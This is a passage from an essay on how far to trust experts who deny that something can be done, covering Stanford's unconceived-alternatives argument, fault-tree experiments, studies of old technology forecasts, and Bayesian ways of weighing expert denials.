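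Stanford answered that there may be no end of serious alternatives, so a scientific community could keep finding them forever. Ruhmkorff thinks that Stanford has no evidence for this. He points out that even if people are bad at noticing tigers, it doesn't follow that there are always tigers about. Stanford's cases show that there were unnoticed rivals to theories that have since been abandoned. To learn how common such rivals are, Stanford would also have to examine theories that have lasted, but neither side can use those, because Stanford cannot name an unconceived rival to a present theory and a realist cannot prove that there isn't one.

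The heredity cases have a further weakness as a sample. Darwin, Galton and Weismann proposed successive theories of the same thing, and at most one of those theories could be right. It was therefore certain before Stanford examined them that at least two were false, and Ruhmkorff counts them as one case instead of three.

He adds that past failures may even be encouraging. If a question has only five plausible answers, then refuting four of them leaves the fifth almost certainly right. If it has a thousand, refuting four tells us almost nothing about the current favourite. Stanford's history fits both possibilities equally well. (A long and fruitless search for rivals may itself suggest that few exist, which philosophers call the no-alternatives argument.)

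Ruhmkorff accepts that anyone who fully believes a theory because its known rivals have been ruled out needs some reason to think that no serious rival remains, and he says that realists have not given one. Likewise, an expert who flatly says that something can't be done because the known methods fail needs some reason to think that no unknown method would work.

### Cherry-picking and self-defeat

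Moti Mizrahi makes the complaint about sampling in general terms in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*. The usual evidence for the pessimistic induction is a list of twelve abandoned theories that the philosopher Larry Laudan published in 1981, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Mizrahi points out that Laudan picked these theories to argue against realism rather than drawing them at random, so they cannot show how often theories fail. In a later paper, Mizrahi says that Stanford's induction has similar faults. Saatsi (2019), in *Historical inductions, Old and New*, finds that both inductions reach stronger conclusions than the historical evidence supports.

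Mizrahi also objects that Stanford's argument defeats itself. Philosophers have a record of missing objections, much as scientists have a record of missing rival theories. For example, Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation, and in 1981 Ned Block answered with an imagined machine that would pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If the scientists' record is a reason not to believe scientific theories, as Stanford argues, then the philosophers' record is a reason not to believe philosophical theories, including his own.

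Fabio Sterpetti defended Stanford by recasting the argument as a deduction. In his version, history shows that theorists miss alternatives, there is no reason to think they have improved, and nobody can prove that a given theory has no unconceived rivals, so nobody can know that it is true. Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford’s New Induction over the History of Science*, replied that Stanford himself repeatedly calls the argument inductive, and that the new version only moves the doubtful step into a premise. He also thought Sterpetti was demanding certainty, a standard that hardly any knowledge could meet.

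Mizrahi seems right about the sampling, and we cannot estimate from three hand-picked biologists how often scientists miss a serious rival theory. The charge of self-defeat is weaker. It applies to somebody who firmly believes that we should not believe scientific theories, but not to somebody who merely doubts that a particular list is complete. That person can also admit to doubts about philosophy without contradiction.

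Rowbottom's version of the argument avoids both of Mizrahi's objections because it does not generalise from the past. He only asks realists why they are confident that a theory's probability would stay high if scientists knew of all its unconceived rivals. This puts the burden of proof on whoever is confident, which seems fair when an expert advises a government that it can ignore a danger, though it may be unfair to a physicist doing ordinary research.

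### Which alternatives count

Stanford separates serious rival theories from fantasies by asking whether an actual scientific community later accepted them. Magnus objects that whether a theory deserves attention depends on what people know at the time. In 1785 all the available observations fitted special relativity as well as they fitted Newton's theory, because even at the speed the Earth moves round the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, the two theories differ by only about five parts in a billion. But a physicist who proposed relativity then could have given no reason to prefer it, and his colleagues would have been right to ignore it.

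Magnus adds that if later acceptance made a theory serious all along, we would have to take every fantasy seriously. For example, somebody might one day unplug us from a computer simulation, and we would then accept that we had been living in one, but that possibility gives us no reason to worry about it today. Muntean (2025) raises the related difficulty of explaining how an unconceived theory differs from the accepted one when the same evidence supports both.

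Stanford replied that he had considered only a few decades and people with a shared background, so changing standards could not explain what they missed. He added that if some feature of their time did limit Darwin and his colleagues, then features of our own time presumably limit us. This is a fair reply, but its conclusion is vaguer than his original one, because it leaves open whether we are missing anything important.

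The difficulty mostly disappears with methods, because a method counts if it works, however absurd experts would have found it beforehand. We may excuse a physicist of 1785 for ignoring relativity, because we are judging whether he reasoned well. Someone who has to prepare for a danger also wants to know whether an expert's denial is true, and the denial can be false even if every sensible expert would have dismissed the method that works.

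Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, argues that people blame Darwin for missing an idea because they attach duties to the role of scientist, as they do to other roles. A doctor ought to weigh all the possible treatments for a patient, even if long hours leave her too tired to do it. Sample suggests that a scientist likewise ought not to believe a theory that has no remaining rivals merely because of the limits of the scientist's own time and place. He admits that nobody can fully escape those limits, and suggests that we might either hold scientists to the duty or revise it.

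An expert adviser has a duty to say which methods she considered, how long she spent looking for others, and whether anyone with different training has looked too. When Lord Cherwell told ministers in 1943 that the German rocket was impossible, he could have added that he had considered only solid fuel. It would be odd to blame an expert for failing to foresee every method, since nobody can.

### From theories to methods

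Stanford wrote about theories, but his argument probably applies more strongly to methods. Only one of several incompatible theories can be true, so an unconceived theory is a threat only if it is better than the current one. An unconceived method doesn't have to be better than the known ones, because many methods can work at once and any one of them is enough to refute a denial.

Rowbottom extends Stanford's argument to instruments, experiments and methods, and his examples show that useful methods can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth with a torsion balance, a rod hung on a fine wire that twists in response to very weak forces. Newton, whose theory of gravity made sense of the measurement, had died 71 years earlier.

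The blind trial is an even better example because it needs hardly any equipment. The experimenter keeps people from knowing which treatment they are receiving, so that their expectations cannot affect the result. This was possible centuries earlier, but the first recorded case dates from the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated a supposed healing force called animal magnetism. Before then, an expert who said that nobody could separate a remedy's effect from the effect of the patient's faith in it would have been right about the methods of the day.

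The number of overlooked methods matters as well as how likely each is to work. If experts have missed $n$ methods, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.98^n$. That is about 18 per cent for ten methods and 87 per cent for a hundred. But methods are rarely independent. If all hundred need the same rare material, and there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone can get it, the chance that at least one works is at most 5 per cent. An expert who can point to such a shared requirement can therefore put an upper limit on the chance of success without listing the methods.

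Even after somebody thinks of a missing method, using it may take decades. The physicist Leonard Schiff suggested in 1960 that a gyroscope in orbit could test Einstein's theory of gravity. The satellite built to do this, Gravity Probe B, flew more than forty years later, and the final results appeared in 2011. A prediction in 1960 that nobody would carry out such a test within twenty years would have been right, even though the method was already known.

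### Limits that cover unknown methods

Some limits apply to every method of a certain kind, including those that nobody has conceived. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found one for engines that turn heat into work. The largest fraction of the heat that such an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero):

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}.$$

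A heat engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can be at most 40 per cent efficient. If an inventor's engine reached 50 per cent, it would turn 100 joules of heat into 50 joules of work and pass the other 50 to the cold side. That work could run an ideal 40 per cent engine backwards, as a refrigerator, which would take 75 joules from the cold side and deliver 125 to the hot side. Together the two machines would move 25 joules from cold to hot with nothing to drive them, which never happens. The inventor's engine is therefore impossible, whatever mechanism it uses.

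Carnot believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, a theory on Laudan's list of abandoned theories. Around 1850, physicists gave up caloric and proved Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines again without it. Petrol engines, diesels and jets came later, and all obey that limit. This supports Chakravartty's view that a sound result can survive when the theory that produced it is abandoned, and it is the best reply to anyone who uses Stanford's argument to dismiss every denial.

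Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell is not a heat engine, because it turns the chemical energy of its fuel directly into electricity. Someone who took 40 per cent as the most that any method could get out of a fuel at those temperatures would therefore have been wrong. When an expert cites a law, it matters whether the law covers every way of producing the effect or only one type of device.

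People also fail to conceive of obstacles, which makes problems look easier than they are. Rowbottom takes an example from the oceanographer David Cartwright's history of the tides. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further. But real tides depend on phenomena that nobody had yet imagined, such as Kelvin waves, which travel along coasts under the influence of the Earth's rotation. Even for idealised seas, mathematicians could not solve the equations for well over a century, until they had modern computers.

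Szilard likewise had the right principle for the chain reaction in 1933, but he didn't know that uranium-238 would later absorb many of Fermi's neutrons. Unforeseen obstacles like this are a good reason to doubt an inventor's timetable. They are a weaker reason to deny that the invention is possible, because a new obstacle often blocks only one method, and the denial is correct only if every method fails.

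### How well people judge whether a list is complete

If experts could tell when their lists were incomplete, they could allow for it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, published by three psychologists in 1978, on how well people do this. The psychologists asked three groups of college students why a car might fail to start, and gave each group a fault tree, a branching diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can break down. The full tree had six main branches, for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips belonged to each branch.

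Two of the groups received trees with three of the six branches missing. One of these trees omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree had put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other" and 39 per cent under the three branches missing from this shorter tree, so somebody who noticed what was missing should have put 46.8 per cent under "other". The group with the shorter tree put only about 16 per cent there, double the figure for the full tree. The three remaining branches must then have received about 84 per cent between them, compared with 53 per cent on the full tree.

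The instructions had told the students that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, so a general warning was not enough. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start. By the same reasoning, an expert who can name only two ways for an AI system to do something dangerous may judge the danger to be smaller than an expert who can name six.

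Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, even though the branches covered things every mechanic knows about, such as the ignition. They had failed to bring to mind something they knew. Experts probably allow even less well for methods nobody has thought of, because they can't bring those to mind at all, though the experiment did not test this.

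Later researchers have argued about why it happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The second is ambiguity, since it may be unclear whether a fault belongs under "other" or under a named branch. The third is credibility, because people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes. If credibility explains much of the effect, the students were more reasonable than they seem, as it is usually sensible to assume that an engineer's diagram includes the main faults. But people who trust an expert's list of methods in the same way will overlook any method the expert missed.

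*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still failed to allow fully for the missing branches. This is more favourable to experts than the result with the mechanics, though expertise didn't remove the problem in either case.

Engineers who work on large projects have been overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and none did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, all seven ranges would miss only about once in 128 tries. Designers of new dams did not usually calculate a probability of failure, although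 about one dam in 300 fails when the reservoir is first filled.

A listener can get a rough idea of what is missing by asking two experts to list methods separately. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the experts list $a$ and $b$ methods and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}.$$

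Suppose one expert lists twelve methods and the other ten. If eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15. The experts have named 14 different methods, so perhaps only one is missing. If just three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40, and the experts have named only 19.

This estimate will usually be too low. Two experts who learned the subject from the same textbooks will tend to list the same methods, even if the textbooks leave out many others. Choosing experts from different fields helps, and AI systems can now suggest more methods. But a method that nobody could conceive with present knowledge will not appear on any list, so a large overlap between lists is not evidence that no such method exists.

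## Counting the denials that proved right

An expert who denies that something can be done may overlook many methods and still be right, because those methods may not work either. Learning how often denials fail requires counting them. People retell the stories about Newcomb, Rutherford and Cherwell because those denials failed, so the stories can't replace a count.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. One was human hibernation lasting months or years. Anyone who said in 1967 that this would not happen by 2000 was right, but no book of quotations includes the remark. When somebody builds a thing that was said to be impossible, the failed denial becomes a striking story and people remember it. No such event draws attention to a correct denial, so a selection effect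 distorts the set of cases people remember.

### Four denials that have held

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube with ruler and compasses. At the time the academicians relied largely on a long history of failure. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s, and mathematicians proved the three geometrical tasks impossible in 1837 and 1882. All the Academy's denials held, but it had picked problems that people had failed to solve for centuries, so its record is a poor guide to denials about anything new.

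The denial of cold fusion rests mainly on failed replication. In March 1989 two electrochemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had fused inside palladium electrodes in a laboratory cell and given off heat. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result found nothing. Physicists also objected that about half of ordinary deuterium fusions release a neutron, so one watt of fusion power should produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger everyone in the room. To answer this objection, a believer had to suppose that fusion in a metal follows some unknown course.

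Google later paid about 10 million dollars for a new investigation by several universities and laboratories, described in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019). None of 420 samples gave excess heat, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative* (2019) by the chemist David Ball, who thinks the subject discredited. If each sample had a chance $p$ of working, the chance of 420 failures is $(1-p)^{420}$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about 0.7 per cent. So samples made in this way almost never work, if they work at all. But the team also wrote that nobody had yet credibly produced the conditions that cold fusion supposedly needs. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, researchers who reported excess heat in the 1990s saw it only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, a state that is hard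 to maintain. The failures therefore don't rule out cold fusion, though a supporter can use the same excuse for any number of them.

*Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (UBC, 2025) reports that a University of British Columbia group, which had taken part in that investigation, used electrochemistry to raise a fusion rate. The group fired deuterium ions at a palladium target and used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into it. The rate rose by 15 per cent on average, but Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. The result does not support the 1989 claim, because an accelerator drives the nuclei together, but it would have proved wrong an expert who said that electrochemistry could not affect fusion at all.

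Researchers settled the case of LK-99 much faster. In July 2023 a group in Seoul reported that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Its resistance fell sharply near 104 °C, and some samples partly floated above a magnet. Within weeks other researchers traced the fall in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes its structure at about that temperature, and the floating to ordinary magnetism. Pure crystals were insulators. This evidence is stronger than failed replication alone because it also explains what the group saw. But it rules out only LK-99. No known physical law forbids a room-temperature superconductor, so an expert who denied that anyone would ever find one would need a different argument.

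A denial can also hold for decades without anyone proving it. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where needed. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that nobody could build one. He said the machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that an assembler needs no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips.

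In 2003, the year of their last published exchange, a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. This showed that mechanical force can control at least one chosen reaction, though it is far from a machine that builds objects. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler or proved that one is impossible, and little money has gone into trying. A count of correct denials should therefore treat Smalley as right about the first twenty years and leave "never" undecided.

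### Studies of old forecasts

Several researchers have collected old forecasts and checked them. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast, on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasts made by different methods. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extends that work to forecasts at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checks predictions about land warfare in 2020 from reports, a magazine article and a novel.

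| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 on technology | event came near the forecast year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, ten or more years ahead | event came near the forecast year | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | a working system existed anywhere | 76% |

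Much of the difference comes from the scoring rules. Fye and Mullins allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was right if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003, but wrong if it arrived in 1995. Kott and Perconti did not penalise early arrival and accepted a tested prototype in any country. They also turned statements such as "it is possible, if research goes well" into flat predictions, which could lower the forecasters' score. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* and found 12 right, or 37.5 per cent, somewhat below the figure Albright's panel gave for the full hundred.

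Accuracy also varied by subject. Albright's panel judged that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He attributes the higher accuracy in computers and communication to steady trends in cost and performance that were already visible in 1967.

### Whether forecasters were too hopeful

Kahn and Wiener were certainly over-optimistic. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the hundred forecasts on their list, about twice the share that came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they had meant something weaker. But they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must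 have thought the first hundred likelier than that. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast and found that their predictions had also been over-optimistic.

Mullins, by contrast, reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Fye and colleagues found the same. The method partly produces this balance. Nobody can calculate how late an event is until it happens, so Mullins's averages cover only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The other 187 include the most over-optimistic forecasts, whose events had still not happened decades later.

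Nearly all the forecasts that came from experts' opinions are from a 1964 study by RAND, an American research institute. These experts were too hopeful about what would happen, since only 19 of the 58 forecasts that Mullins analysed had come true by the time of the check. Those 19 came true about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and that other methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, the experts were worse than any other group at predicting whether an event would occur, but a single study from 1964 is too narrow to judge experts in general.

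### Why these studies rarely isolate denials

The main reason is that the forecasts came from studies that governments and companies commissioned to learn what was coming, so they list what their authors expected to happen. Someone who thinks a technology hopeless usually says so in a letter, an interview or a committee room, and nobody collects the remark. In the blog post *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression that futurists were often right about what was feasible but too optimistic about dates, whereas respectable opinion greatly underestimated what was feasible. If so, these studies have mostly sampled the optimists. He acknowledged that a systematic survey would be needed to check his impression.

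Denials also fit badly into the usual scoring, because a thing that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast. And they can be as vague as other predictions. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from Mullins's collection, made in 1983, that large corporate farms with absentee owners "will not account for a significant number of farms" by 2000. Nobody can say how many farms are significant. (Positive forecasts were sometimes no better. The RAND experts predicted a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984, although soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942.)

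Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not believe would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's panel rated the hundred likely innovations but not these ten denials.

The nearest thing to a test of denials is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. A textbook chapter, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* in *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, gives the results by field: 18 per cent right for housing, 78 per cent for new materials, and 45 per cent in the middle of the range. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay as they were did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change, though Wise may have had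 too few predictions of no change to detect a difference. These predictions are also only partly denials, because someone can expect no change on the grounds that a technology is too expensive or that nobody wants it.

Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 study that did include denials. Its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Kott and Perconti's summary does not show how many of the five errors were denials, so the accuracy of the denials could be anywhere from 44 per cent (four of nine) to 100 per cent.

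In a similar study, *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) checked forecasts that fifty professionals had made in 1987 on 31 possible changes in the treatment of brain injury. The professionals were right about 80 per cent of the time on whether a change would occur. Most of their errors were predictions of changes that did not happen, so few of the mistakes were denials. But they were forecasting the habits of their own profession, which is easier than judging whether an unknown method exists.

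### Aird's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

Without a proper count, people fall back on the famous cases. Aird, who objected that writers had hand-picked these, suggests in a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting* that people looking for failed forecasts would have found four almost as easily if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent of the time. If the four were instead drawn at random, the chance that all of them were wrong would be $0.01^4$, or one in a hundred million, if experts were right 99 per cent of the time, compared with $0.99^4$, or 96 per cent, if they were right 1 per cent of the time.

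Aird is right only if the pool of forecasts is large. With $n$ independent denials, each with a chance $p$ of failing, the chance that at least four fail is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and a thousand denials, the probability of at least four failures is about 99 per cent, so a diligent searcher would almost certainly have four to find. For a hundred denials the probability is only about 2 per cent, and finding four failures would be strong evidence that experts fail more often than one time in a hundred.

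Kokotajlo's reply depends on the same point. He argued that two surprises among the hundred or so most important technologies make a rate of at least 2 per cent. He added that nuclear weapons and aeroplanes might both belong in the top twenty, which would make the rate 10 per cent. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered, and answered only that Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seem to be writing about technology in general, a much larger pool.

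The 2 per cent figure is uncertain. Gliders had carried people before the Wrights flew, and newspapers discussed uranium explosives in 1939, so by a strict standard only one of the two surprises might count, or neither. If both count and the hundred technologies are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent range is about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Three of Aird's four cases also concern nuclear energy, so the four cover only two technologies and are not independent failures. Even in a pool of only a hundred technologies with a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least two failures is about 26 per cent, so finding two would not be very surprising.

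A bigger difficulty is that Kokotajlo estimates how often the arrival of an important technology surprises people, whereas someone who has just heard a denial wants to know how often a technology that experts deny arrives anyway. Suppose that experts confidently denied a thousand technologies, and ten of these arrived and were among the hundred most important. Then 10 per cent of important technologies came as a surprise, but only 1 per cent of the denials were wrong. If the experts had denied only twenty technologies and the same ten had arrived, the rate of surprise would still be 10 per cent, but half the denials would have been wrong.

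Kokotajlo's argument shows that experts sometimes miss something of the first importance. It cannot show how often their denials are wrong, because nobody knows how many technologies they have denied would work. Aird's argument shows that the anecdotes are compatible with experts' denials very rarely being wrong, but it gives no reason to think that such errors are rare.

Kokotajlo also proposed a better sample. AI Impacts, a research group, had collected cases in which a technology improved much faster than its past trend. It chose them for the size of the jump rather than because an expert had been wrong, so someone could look up what experts had said before each one. This sample would still include only technologies that succeeded, so it would miss every correct denial.

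### What the record supports for each kind of denial

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. The evidence for the base rate of correct denials differs greatly among denials based on a law of nature, the lack of a method, cost and timing.

Denials that correctly apply a well-tested law of nature have an almost perfect record. When a denial based on such a law failed, as Bickerton's did, the law still held and the expert had misapplied it. The reliability of these denials therefore depends on how often experts misapply laws, which nobody has measured. The rate is probably low for old denials that many people have tried to refute, such as the denial of perpetual motion, and higher for one person's calculation about a new machine.

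Denials that rest on the lack of a known method are usually right when somebody has announced a result and careful replications have failed, as with cold fusion and LK-99. There is no reliable figure for how often such denials prove right about what people will discover later. Wise's result suggests that they were often wrong in a period of rapid invention, while the results on brain injury suggest that such errors can be rare in a slow-moving field.

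None of these studies reports denials about cost separately. Albright's result gives some guidance, because the forecasts that did best were in the field where costs had been falling steadily. In such a field, an expert's claim that something will remain too expensive is weak unless she can explain why costs will stop falling.

The best evidence is on denials about timing, though it is indirect. Albright's panel judged that 55 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations had not arrived by 2000, so someone who had denied that any would arrive by then would have been right about those 55. Denying everything takes no knowledge, so an expert who picks which innovations to deny should do considerably better, but the studies do not show how much better. Even if only 10 per cent of an expert's denials were wrong, that would be too many to ignore when deciding whether to prepare for a danger.

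### A dataset that would settle it

To measure these rates, researchers would have to choose their sources before looking for failures. They could go through every issue of a few scientific journals and magazines over a century, along with testimony to legislatures and reports by official advisers, and record every statement that something could not be done. For each one they would note the exact claim, the period it covered, the reason given, the speaker's field and any stated probability. The people who decide what a statement means should not know how it turned out. Claims of "never" that have not yet failed would count as right so far, with a note of how many years they have held. The researchers would also need predictions from the same sources that things could be done, to see whether the experts could distinguish what was possible from what was not.

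The collection would have to be large. Among fifty denials, failure rates of 2 and 10 per cent would produce about one and five failures, and chance could easily hide the difference. Among four hundred, they would produce about eight and forty, a difference that is much easier to detect. For AI, researchers can avoid much of this work by asking in advance for the probability that something will happen by a given date, as the organisers of a forecasting tournament did in 2022.

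One obstacle has been the labor required. As *The track record of futurists seems fine* explains, Arb Research scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they had thought seriously about the future and were not famous merely for being right. The scoring took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer then tried o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on a newspaper article by Asimov. It found ten of the fourteen predictions that Arb had found, and gave seven of the ten the same score. Today's models should do better, so researchers could now search a century of magazines at modest cost. But a language model has usually been trained on text about which inventions succeeded, which could influence which remarks it classifies as denials. Researchers would have to check a random sample of its choices by hand, including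 passages in which it found no denials.

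## Turning a denial into a probability

Nobody has built such a dataset, so any probability for a particular denial has to come from rough estimates. How to combine them depends on whether the expert has stated only an opinion, given an argument, or reported that people have searched for a method and found none. In the examples below, figures without a named source are invented.

### Treating the expert as a test

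A listener can treat an expert's denial as a doctor treats a blood test result, by considering how often it occurs when the capability is feasible and how often when it is not. Suppose the listener gives a capability a 20 per cent chance of being feasible before asking anyone. Of 1,000 such capabilities, 200 would be feasible and 800 would not. If experts deny 95 per cent of the infeasible ones and 40 per cent of the feasible ones, they make 760 correct denials and 80 false ones. The chance that a denied capability is feasible is then 80 in 840, or about 9.5 per cent. If experts instead deny only 5 per cent of the feasible ones, 10 of their 770 denials are false, and the chance is about 1.3 per cent.

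The same sum is quicker in odds:

$$\text{odds against afterwards} = \text{odds against beforehand} \times \frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{infeasible})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{feasible})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an expert is to make the denial if it is true than if it is false. If the odds against the capability start at 4 to 1, a ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, raises them to 9.5 to 1. A ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, raises them to 76 to 1.

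The weak point is that hardly anybody knows how often experts deny that feasible things can be done. The studies of old forecasts did not measure this rate. It should be easier to measure than how often denials turn out to be wrong, because achievements are on record. A researcher could list what AI systems have learned to do in the past five years and look up what specialists said about each item beforehand.

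The capabilities on the list would have to resemble the one in question. Suppose that 95 of every 100 feasible capabilities are obviously feasible, so experts never deny them, and that the other five look doubtful, so experts deny them all. Experts then deny only 5 per cent of feasible capabilities overall, but they deny every feasible one that looks doubtful, and those are the ones people ask about. Denying a doubtful-looking capability is therefore almost no evidence against it, and the listener's estimate of 20 per cent stays at about 20 per cent.

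### Competence and incentives

For this purpose, an expert is competent if she denies infeasible things much more often than feasible ones. If she denies 95 per cent of both, her denial gives no information about whether something is feasible, however distinguished she is. Many denials about AI also span two fields. A virologist may know every obstacle in the laboratory but not what the latest models can do, and the reverse may be true of a computer scientist. Asking each of them about the part they know is better than averaging their opinions of the whole.

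Incentives change the two rates in a similar way. Suppose a company's scientist, whose employer would face new rules if a capability were real, denies 99 per cent of infeasible capabilities and 80 per cent of feasible ones. His denial lowers a 20 per cent chance that a capability is feasible only to 17 per cent. If he admits that it is feasible, the chance rises to 83 per cent, because he would hardly ever say so if it were false.

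Now suppose that a consultant who sells protection against the danger warns about 95 per cent of feasible capabilities and 40 per cent of infeasible ones. Her warning raises the probability from 20 per cent to only 37 per cent, but her saying there is nothing to worry about lowers it to 2 per cent. In both cases the statement against the speaker's interest is the stronger evidence. An AI company may want to look harmless to regulators and formidable to investors, so the weight of its statement also depends on which of them it is addressing.

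### When the argument may be flawed

An expert who gives an argument often arrives at a probability far below 1 per cent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn against taking such a number at face value, because it is only the probability of the event $X$ if the argument is sound. The full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

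Suppose that an expert's argument puts the chance of $X$ at one in a million, that the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the chance of $X$ is 5 per cent if the argument is flawed. The first term is just under 0.000001 and the second is $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. The total is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the expert's figure. If the expert had called $X$ impossible, the first term would be zero and the total would still be one in 2,000.

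People easily drop the condition that the argument is sound. Computational Complexity relates that in 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained about press reports that nobody could improve on the standard way of comparing two sequences. Researchers had shown this only by assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis, which proved false ten years later.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of error. Journals in the MEDLINE medical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dose errors about 1 to 2 per cent of the time when they give drugs. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results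 contained errors.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Journals do not retract every flawed paper, so the rate of serious flaws must be higher than the retraction rate. But most of the errors in the 11 per cent came from rounding or copying, and such slips often do not change the conclusion.

Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. If each is adequate 99 times in 100, the whole argument is flawed about 3 per cent of the time. Bickerton's theory (the conservation of energy) and arithmetic were right, but he modelled a shell when he should have modelled a rocket. The designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test also used a flawed model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

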